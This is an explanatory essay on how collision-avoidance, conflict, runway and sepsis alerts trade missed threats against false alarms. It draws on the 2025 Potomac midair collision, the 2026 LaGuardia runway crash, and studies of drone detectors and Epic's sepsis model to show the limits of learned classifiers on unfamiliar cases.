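The first alert is the traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the symbol for the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The advisory does not recommend any action. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the 2025 collision, instructed pilots in its manual to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The threshold depends on height, so the advisory comes about 20 seconds before closest approach near the ground but can come 48 seconds before at high altitude.

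If the aircraft continue to converge, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. It recommends an action, such as climbing, descending or levelling off, but never a turn, and pilots must follow it immediately. To choose between up and down, the software projects both manoeuvres, assuming that the pilot responds within five seconds, and compares the vertical gap each would produce. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre that gives a large enough gap.

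TCAS II units coordinate by radio so that they don't direct both aircraft to climb or both to descend. The first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Coordination helps only if both crews follow the instructions, and one crew did not before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany.

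TCAS II also depends on the other aircraft's equipment. If the other aircraft's transponder does not report altitude, TCAS II can give a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory, because it cannot compare the two aircraft's altitudes. An aircraft without a working transponder does not trigger any alert.

TCAS II is a rule-based classifier that assumes aircraft will keep moving roughly as they are, which causes a well-known kind of nuisance alert. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and its crew intends to follow the controller's instruction to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When the airliner is 1,500 feet below, it is projected to reach the other aircraft's height in 30 seconds, and TCAS II may instruct the other crew to climb although nobody has made a mistake. Engineers have revised the software to reduce these alerts, but the NTSB reports that they still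 occur. Resolution advisories are also frequent when pilots keep clear of each other by eye, because they may safely pass closer than the software allows for.

### Why TCAS II gives no instructions near the ground

TCAS II withholds all resolution advisories when an aircraft is below 900 feet above the ground in a descent, or below 1,100 feet in a climb. The 100-foot margin on either side of the nominal 1,000-foot limit stops the function from switching on and off when an aircraft flies near 1,000 feet. Traffic advisories continue below the limit, but their voice alerts stop at 400 feet in a descent, leaving only a yellow warning on the display.

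In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, NTSB investigator Wagner (2026) describes the height limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. In the original design, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land, and a pilot who obeyed one would have abandoned a safe landing. Aircraft this low also have little room to escape downwards, so TCAS II stops recommending descents slightly above the general limit.

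Transponders have improved since then. Mode S transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, so software could ignore just the waiting aircraft, but the limits did not change.

Resolution advisories never sound below 900 feet on the approach, as if their threshold there were infinitely high. They therefore produce no false alarms at those heights, but they also miss every real conflict. This trade-off is reasonable if low-level conflicts between flying aircraft are very rare, but much less so at an airport where helicopters regularly pass beneath landing airliners.

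### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the successor to TCAS II. To design its alerts, engineers write a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties. A computer uses these to work out when an alert is worthwhile, so engineers do not write the alert conditions directly.

The motion model assigns probabilities to several possible paths instead of projecting only one. An aircraft in a steady climb will probably hold that climb for the next second, but it may level off or climb faster. The model also allows for pilots who respond late to an advisory. The list of penalties includes a large one for a near collision and a much smaller one for issuing an advisory. There is also a penalty for reversing an earlier advisory, because a crew that has just started to climb would have to change direction.

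The computer begins at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. At that moment, a situation has a high cost if the aircraft are dangerously close and no cost if they are not. For every situation that could exist one second earlier, the computer calculates the expected cost of each action, including giving no advisory:

expected cost = cost of the action now + average cost of the situations that may follow

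For each possible situation, the computer averages the penalties of the situations that could follow, weighting each by its probability. It records the action with the lowest expected penalty, then repeats the calculation for the second before that, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, produces a large table of best actions, which engineers load into the aircraft's equipment. In flight, the equipment estimates the present situation from its sensors and looks up the action. The NTSB describes the models behind ACAS X as based on machine learning, but the table does not change in flight.

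Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. At first, the risk of a near collision is 0.5% with silence and 0.1% with an advisory. The expected penalty is 5 for silence (0.5% of 1,000) and 11 for the advisory (0.1% of 1,000, plus 10), so no alert sounds. A few seconds later, the risks have risen to 4% and 0.5%. The expected penalty is now 40 for silence and 15 for the advisory, so the alert sounds. This example leaves out the option of alerting later, which the full calculation includes. That option allows ACAS X to hold off while a climbing aircraft might still level off, as long as there is time to act if it doesn't.

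If the designers had set the penalty for an advisory at 2 instead of 10, the alert would have sounded at the earlier point, because the total penalty for issuing the advisory would have been only 3. The calculation finds the best action for a given set of penalties, but people have to decide how many unnecessary climbs are worth one avoided collision, just as they decide where to put a threshold.

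ACAS X also has better data. Since 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity at least once a second (ADS-B Out) through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ACAS X receives these broadcasts (ADS-B In) and uses them alongside transponder replies, which it can also use to check whether a broadcast position is genuine.

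FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced the overall alert rate by 65% compared with TCAS II. Moving a threshold could not have done both, so if the figures are right, ACAS Xa is better at distinguishing dangerous encounters from harmless ones. But the figures come from simulations of a selected set of real-world encounters, and may not apply in places with unusual traffic.

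No aircraft had an operational ACAS Xa system when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The technical standards had been complete since 2018, but European regulators did not accept them until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify in Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can still build existing designs, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

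### One tower alert for three kinds of conflict

The tower at Reagan National receives its conflict alert from the regional approach control centre's radar system. Three algorithms independently check each pair of aircraft for what the FAA calls linear, maneuver and proximity conflicts. Some predict where the aircraft are going, while others use only their current positions.

The controller receives the same alert whichever algorithm detects the conflict. A tone sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside both aircraft on the radar display, and the pair appears in a list. The controller then has to work out from the display whether the aircraft are seconds from colliding or are close together but already flying apart.

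Combining detectors in this way catches more conflicts but also produces more false alarms. If each of three algorithms wrongly flagged 5% of harmless passes, and their errors were independent, the combined alert would sound on about 14% of them. The errors of real algorithms overlap, so the increase would be smaller. The display also omits useful information about what triggered the alert, since a predicted collision course may call for a faster reaction than closeness alone.

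*Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) studied how controllers respond to such alerts. According to the NTSB, the study analysed 607 conflict alerts from 22 control facilities and estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in the airspace around airports. When they did act, they had done so before the alert sounded in 67% of cases.

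*Safer Skies*, an article by FAA researchers in UXPA Magazine, appears to describe the same study. It gives a wider range, 81–97%, for conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings together. None of the alerts that controllers left unanswered led to a violation of the safety rules, so the controllers were ignoring the right alerts, at least in that sample. Many alerts were brief, and either the controller had already dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. A program that works from radar tracks has no record of the instruction a controller has just radioed, and the tracks take time to show the pilot's response.

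Other control systems produce false alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them false. One cause was that the system combined misaligned data from different position sensors. Better alignment would reduce those errors, but not nuisance alerts. According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely.

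### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was following the Potomac River south past the airport on a published helicopter route. Its crew were on a training evaluation with night vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet flown by PSA Airlines, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. The tower controller asked the jet's crew to circle to runway 33 instead, and they accepted. The new approach crossed the river and the helicopter's path.

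About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The controller said it was "circling" to runway 33, but that word is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. The instructor pilot replied he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation, and the controller approved.

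The NTSB reconstructed the last half minute from radar data and the recorders on both aircraft:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | TCAS II gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief press of a radio switch on board blocks most of the message |
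| 15 | The instructor pilot says he has an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
| 1 | The jet's crew detect the helicopter |
| 0 | The conflict alert begins again and the aircraft collide |

TCAS II worked as designed. When it gave the traffic advisory, the aircraft were about 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. At that speed they were 18 seconds from meeting, close to the 20-second threshold for that height. The jet was 448 feet above the ground, so TCAS II could not issue a resolution advisory. If the jet had been 50 feet lower, its crew would not have heard a voice alert either.

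The spoken traffic advisory did not include the helicopter's position, so the pilots would have had to find it on the display and then pick it out against the city lights. They were also turning onto their final approach by hand. The recording has no sign of them discussing the alert.

The controller responded about six seconds after the conflict alert began, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Conflict alerts were common in the tower. Investigators could hear one in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions from the half hour before the collision. A single alert could last through several transmissions, but radar data for the final 18 minutes show five separate alerts. Controllers told the investigators that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

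The NTSB says that frequent nuisance alerts can dull controllers' responses, but this controller did respond, and to the right pair of aircraft. He asked the helicopter crew a question, and their answer appeared to settle the matter. He did not give either crew a safety alert, the urgent warning that FAA procedures prescribe when aircraft are unsafely close to each other, which can include an instruction to turn or climb immediately. An alert that showed the severity of the conflict might have prompted a stronger warning, but no one can prove that from this accident.

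The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, and its failure to review the route or act on earlier warnings of collision risk. Controllers and pilots also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The helicopter crew did not apply visual separation effectively and probably never identified the right aircraft.

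The Board also listed as causes the heavy workload in the tower, where one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and the Army's failure to make sure that its pilots understood the errors their altimeters could have. The route had a maximum height of 200 feet at that point, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The Board listed the limits of the alerting systems on the two aircraft only as a contributing factor.

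### Whether different alerts would have prevented it

The NTSB and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory simulated how the encounter would have gone with other equipment. The laboratory ran each version at least 100 times with different sensor errors. It counted near midair collisions, which it defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The NTSB separately worked out when displays using ADS-B In would have alerted the crews.

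| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with its present height limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk falls by more than 90% |
| Draft helicopter version, ACAS Xr, on the Black Hawk, with TCAS II on the jet | Risk falls by more than 50% |
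| ADS-B In display on the jet | Alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
| ADS-B In application on the helicopter crew's tablets | Alert 48 seconds before the collision |

The height limit mattered more than the age of the software. Lowering the limit would have removed most of the risk even with TCAS II, whereas switching to ACAS Xa without lowering the limit would have given the jet's crew only a slightly earlier traffic advisory.

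The ADS-B In alerts would have come much sooner and indicated where to look. The first would have alerted the jet's crew to traffic straight ahead, below them and three miles away. The NTSB cites flight tests in which traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective. Wrong transponder settings kept the helicopter from broadcasting its ADS-B position, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar to a suitably equipped jet. No such equipment was approved for the CRJ700 at the time.

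An accurate alert would probably not have reached the helicopter's crew. They already carried the tablets, and the application could have announced the jet's position aloud, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. Other pilots in the battalion said they did not watch the screens when flying low along the river because the flying demanded too much attention. The helicopter was also only 9 feet above the height at which the application's spoken alerts stop when the simulated alert occurred.

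These results support changing the equipment, but the laboratory assumed that pilots always obeyed a resolution advisory five seconds after it began. It also simulated an encounter known to have ended in a collision, so the results show how often an alert catches that conflict, but not how often the same settings would interrupt safe landings. An ADS-B In alert that sounds 59 seconds ahead might also sound for many helicopters that would have passed safely. The 90% figure is therefore not enough to decide where the height limit should be.

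### The recommendations and the FAA's response

The NTSB's recommendations take account of the second problem. In its letter to the FAA of 17 February, the NTSB (2026) did not ask for an immediate reduction in the height limits. It asked the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could safely use lower ones, and to require them only if it could. It also recommended that the FAA:

- make the tower's conflict alert reflect the severity of the conflict, and train controllers to use the new version;
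- change traffic advisories so that the voice gives the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending;
- require ADS-B In, with an audible alert, wherever it already requires ADS-B Out;
- require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and the helicopter version in the busiest airspace once its standard is ready.

The FAA had dealt with the immediate danger much earlier, in March 2025, by removing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts. It also banned the use of runway 33 during the limited helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. These restrictions do not depend on anyone hearing or believing an alert, but they protect only one location.

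The wider changes have been slower. In *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, Ryan (2026) reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses by mid-September. (DCA is Reagan National's airport code.) According to the NTSB, the FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a rule on ADS-B In. The FAA had issued a directive on keeping helicopters and aeroplanes apart, completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more.

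Ryan (2026) reported in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that in November, Congress was still negotiating a law to require ADS-B In. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had just published their own study of Reagan National Airport (DCA). They recommended prioritising existing traffic alerts for private and other light aircraft while engineers develop more capable systems for helicopters and larger aeroplanes. They also wanted a full safety review before Congress allowed any more flights at the airport.

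### Why the runway alert at LaGuardia stayed silent

A tower alert failed in a different way on the night of 22 March 2026, fourteen months after the collision over the Potomac. An Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The controller had cleared the jet to land and then, about 20 seconds before the collision, cleared the truck and the vehicles with it to cross.

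LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines data from ground radar, transponders and ADS-B to show controllers every aircraft and vehicle, and it sounds an alert when it predicts a conflict on a runway. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) says that ASDE-X gave no alert that night.

Seven emergency vehicles were waiting close together beside the runway. None had a transponder, so ASDE-X had to track them by radar. As they moved, their radar echoes merged and separated, and the system could not establish reliable tracks. At the time of the collision, the display showed two targets for the seven vehicles. Without a reliable track for the truck, ASDE-X could not compare its path with the jet's and did not predict a conflict.

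Changing the alert threshold would not have helped, because the error came at an earlier step. The system had detected something, but it had not located the individual vehicles well enough to predict where any of them would go. Accepting less reliable tracks might have produced an alert, but it could also have produced alerts from stray or merged echoes whenever vehicles gathered near a runway.

A simpler warning fed by the same system did work. Red lights set into the taxiway come on when an aircraft approaches the runway, whether or not a vehicle is waiting. They depend only on the aircraft's track, and the system was tracking the jet well. The lights came on while the truck was standing still and stayed red until about three seconds before the collision, when they went out as designed because the jet had almost reached the crossing. The truck's crew had the controller's permission to cross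 and drove past the lights.

A transponder on the truck would have given ASDE-X a much better track. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2025, ten months before the accident, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators still had to determine whether an alert could have prevented the collision. The truck began to move about 17 seconds before the impact, and the controller first told it to stop roughly five seconds later. An alert set off by the truck's movement could have gained him at most those five seconds, and he would still have had to reach the driver by radio. The truck's turret operator heard the first call to stop but did not realise it was meant for them.

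## Can learned classifiers recognise threats they were not trained on?

When developers cannot write down the conditions that define a threat, they train a classifier, using labelled examples to fit the boundary between threats and non-threats. Nobody can list all the pixel values that make up a small drone in front of a block of flats, or every mix of pulse, temperature and blood results that comes before a patient's organs fail.

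### What training adds and what it leaves in place

A simple learned classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The fitting procedure compares the scores with the correct labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, so its boundary between threats and non-threats can curve and depend on combinations of thousands of features. Fitting uses all the features at once, so nobody has to work out how one exception affects another.

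Training examples determine a classifier's boundary between threats and non-threats only in the range of cases they cover. Outside that range, the classifier still produces a label, but the label depends on how the training procedure happened to extend the boundary. For example, if every friendly aircraft in an air defence classifier's training data had a working transponder, the data would not show how to classify a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

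Some errors would remain even with unlimited examples. Suppose 1,000 log-ins leave identical records, and intruders with stolen passwords made 30 of them. A classifier that uses only those records must give all 1,000 the same label. It makes 30 errors if it labels them all harmless and 970 if it labels them all intruders, so the minimum is 30 errors. In general, if a share q of the cases with the same measurements are threats, the lowest possible error rate for those cases is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The average of this rate over all cases is called the Bayes error. Only a new measurement, such as the location of the user's computer, can reduce it.

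Distribution change is a different problem, in which conditions change between training and use. A new camera changes the measurements, and a rise in attacks changes the base rate. The meaning of a measurement can also change, for example if a new alert prompts doctors to start ordering a blood test earlier.

Opponents also change the distribution, but on purpose. If a classifier misses 5% of the weapons in a test, that figure is an average over the weapons the testers chose. An opponent who finds out which kinds the classifier misses will use those, and the miss rate in an attack could be far above 5%.

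Many classifiers have to assign every object to one of the classes in their training set, even if it belongs to none of them, and they may report high confidence in the wrong label.

### High confidence about an unknown object

Classifiers often turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a microphone system has two labels, "drone" and "bird", and a single feature, x, which measures how steady a sound is. A typical bird has an x of −1 and a typical drone has an x of +1. Training produces a drone score of 2x and a bird score of −2x.

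| Sound | x | Drone score | Bird score | Confidence in "drone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Typical drone | 1 | 2 | −2 | 98.2% |
| Washing machine | 3 | 6 | −6 | 99.9994% |

The classifier gives the washing machine a higher confidence than a real drone because the machine's hum is steadier, which puts it further from the boundary. The training data had no example at x = 3 to correct the score. The percentages must also add up to 100, which leaves nothing for "neither". Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Subtracting 100 from both scores would leave the percentages unchanged, so they cannot show whether the sound resembles either class.

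A classifier can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and still fail on sounds it was not trained on. A system that labels sounds as drones or birds could be right about 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence for drones and birds, and wrong about every washing machine. Adding a third label, "other", helps with sounds similar to the examples of "other" that the developers collected.

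### When a system can learn to spot the unknown

Out-of-distribution detection adds a check on whether an object resembles the training examples. One method, which would fail here, rejects objects whose highest softmax percentage is low. Another measures an object's distance from the known examples. A rule that rejected any sound more than 1.5 units from both the typical bird and the typical drone would reject the washing machine, and the system could then leave the sound to a person. But the rule would accept a hair dryer at x = 1.2, and the classifier would call it a drone. A tighter limit would reject the hair dryer but also some real drones.

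In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the journal version of a 2022 result, Fang, Li and Liu studied whether any procedure can learn this task. The procedure is trained only on examples of the known classes, and must then give each new object its correct known class or the label "unknown". The task counts as learnable if, for every combination of known and unknown classes under consideration, the procedure's error approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve as the number of examples increases.

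"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that, in several situations, no training procedure can reliably learn to detect unknown classes from examples of known classes alone. One such situation is overlap, where unknown objects can resemble known ones. Suppose two airports have identical training recordings of drones and birds. At the first, the unknown objects are hair dryers that sound exactly like some of the drones and are far more common. At the second, they are lawnmowers that sound like neither drones nor birds. The best classifier for the first airport would label the sound that drones and hair dryers share "unknown", while the best one for the second would label it "drone". Because the training recordings are identical, the procedure produces the same classifier for both airports, and it must be wrong about that sound at one of them at least.

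Even if unknown objects never look the same as known ones, learning to detect them can be impossible when the range of possible objects is infinite and the classifiers can draw only limited kinds of boundary. It becomes possible if, for example, the number of possible inputs is also finite and the classifiers are flexible enough to draw any boundary. Digital images of a fixed size are finite in number, so Fang and colleagues have some reason to say that the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In threat detection, though, overlap between known and unknown objects is common.

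Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, because OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, where a fixed number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where harder cases may need more. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learning. However, a security team relying on this weaker guarantee cannot tell when it has collected enough examples, because it does not know in advance how hard its unknown threats will be.

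### Drones in new surroundings

A buyer cannot work out from the theorems how often a particular detector will fail. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured this for drone detectors that use thermal cameras, which record heat and so can work at night. They trained copies of one neural network on different public datasets and tested each copy on all of them. Their main score, mean average precision, combines the hit rate with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

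The copy trained on CST Anti-UAV, a dataset of about 238,000 images, scored 0.75 on CST's own test images and 0.73 on a dataset from Hamburg. It scored 0.01 on a third dataset, LRDDv3, where it missed 99.9% of the drones and 98% of its detections were false. LRDDv3's images were taken from another drone and show heat in artificial colours, whereas the other two datasets use shades of grey. Either difference could have caused the low score.

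Testing on new data did not always lower the score. On the Hamburg test images, the copies trained on CST and LRDDv3 scored higher than the copy trained on Hamburg images (0.73 and 0.75 against 0.69). The surroundings were new to the Hamburg copy too, because its training images show a harbour and the test images show a university campus. Two cameras filmed the same flights in Hamburg. The score barely dropped when a copy trained on the first camera's images was tested on the second's, but a copy trained on the second camera's images scored only 0.46 on the first's, compared with 0.69 for a copy trained on the first's.

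Even on familiar data, every version of the network that Lenhard and colleagues tested on CST missed more than 40% of the drones. The version that missed the fewest (42%) also had the most false detections (37% of its detections). The larger version in the cross-dataset tests missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false.

Some of the misses seem to occur because drones and their backgrounds look alike to the sensor. The larger version of the network missed 65% of drones that were at about the same temperature as their background, and 38% of the others. It missed 12% of drones in scenes over water and 64% in scenes with buildings, even though scenes with buildings made up 43% of the training images, so adding more of them would not necessarily fix the problem. The network examined each image separately, and a system that tracks objects from one image to the next might detect some of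 the drones it missed.

The network also labelled passing aircraft as drones. *UAV-DETR* (2026), which tested a different design, reports the same mistake with birds that closely resemble a drone and fly near one. *SimD3* (2026) added birds to synthetic training images to teach its detectors to tell birds from drones, but the detectors still had difficulty with two sets of real images they had not been trained on.

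### Whether broad pretraining narrows the gap

Developers now often train a network on a large general dataset before training it on threats, hoping it will already have useful features for sounds or images that the smaller threat dataset lacks. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) tested this for drone detection by microphone in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*. They trained some networks only on drone detection and others first on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. For some of the networks trained first on AudioSet, they also varied the training audio artificially, such as by shifting its pitch or simulating microphones.

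They set each threshold so that 1% of one-second background clips from their own equipment caused false alarms, and did not change it afterwards. The table gives the share of drone clips that the networks detected.

| Training | Familiar equipment | Other equipment and places | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detection only | 86.0% | 70.1% | 15.9 points |
| Everyday sounds first | 92.0% | 78.3% | 13.7 points |
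| Everyday sounds first, with artificial variation | 92.1% | 82.5% | 9.6 points |

Pretraining raised both hit rates but narrowed the gap by only about two points. The artificial variation narrowed it by another four. These figures are averages, and results differed widely across the five outside collections. The networks detected over 98% of the clips in two of them. On the hardest collection, the hit rate rose from 17% without pretraining to 66% with all the techniques combined.

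The false alarm rate varied with the type of new sound. It stayed close to 1% on traffic recordings and was about 2% on a varied collection of household, animal and street noises. But within that collection, the final version gave false alarms on 17% of washing machine clips, 16% of chainsaw clips and 14% of insect clips. Reuter and colleagues point out that even a 1% rate means about 36 false one-second detections an hour, which may be too many for a system with no other sensor to check them.

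Vision-language models extend broad pretraining to images paired with text. A user can ask such a model about an object in words, so a new label does not always require new training. *STING-BEE* (2025) applies one to X-ray images of baggage, and trains and tests it on different types of items. For example, the training images include crescent wrenches and claw hammers, and the test images include pipe wrenches and framing hammers. Some of the test items are also concealed in ways that do not occur in the training images.

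That test is harder than one with more pictures of the same tools, but it only measures how well a classifier applies a known label to new varieties of an item, such as recognising a pipe wrench as a wrench. It doesn't measure whether the classifier can detect a prohibited item that nobody has named yet. A user can add a label by typing it, but someone has to think of the item first, just as with a written rule. X-ray images also look very different from the photographs in most general collections, so the gains from pretraining on sound may not carry over to them.

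### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have tested learned alerts on far more real cases than airports or air defence units have. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Its signs are ambiguous because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes.

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each patient a regularly updated score, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

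*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold in the study, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

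Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct prediction. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The exclusion matters because the model used antibiotic orders as a feature, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Counting that as a prediction would make the model look better without helping anyone.

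*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell from other illness in sicker patients. If so, moving the model to a new hospital can make the classes overlap more as well as change the distribution.

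### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had done so. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. The researchers then set each system's threshold to catch 60% of the patients with sepsis:

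| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Harmless cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Alert thresholds also differed so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

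The figures leave out some of the most urgent patients. The model's first-hour scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each system. The alerts were also live during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to order both, those orders could help the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

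Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the second version silently at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and neighbouring areas served by Mass General Brigham. They compared its scores for 198,494 encounters with three official definitions of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

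The choice of patients made an even larger difference. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those the emergency department admitted to hospital. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Including them raises the AUC without making the model any better at the hard cases. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of the other patients, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

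### Why TREWS looked better

A study of a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), was more favourable. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 doctors and nurses at five Johns Hopkins sites used TREWS over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters.

Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis*, analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

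This result is compatible with the Michigan study, which measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from everyone else. Adams and colleagues instead examined whether patients with correct alerts did better when someone responded quickly. Their main comparison excluded false alarms and the patients TREWS had missed, so it could have come out the same with a much less accurate detector.

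The researchers also did not assign patients to quick or slow confirmation at random. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when a ward was quiet or the infection was obvious, and either could improve a patient's chances. The statistical adjustment accounts only for recorded differences. The study is good evidence that a sepsis alert can fit into hospital work and may save lives, but not that TREWS would perform better than Epic's model on the same patients.

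### What a test set can establish

If a detector catches all of 300 randomly chosen threats, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a detector that missed 1% of threats would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. This assumes that future threats come from the same population as the 300. If that population contains no pipe wrenches, the test doesn't show how well the detector recognises them, and testing another 3,000 threats from the same population wouldn't either.

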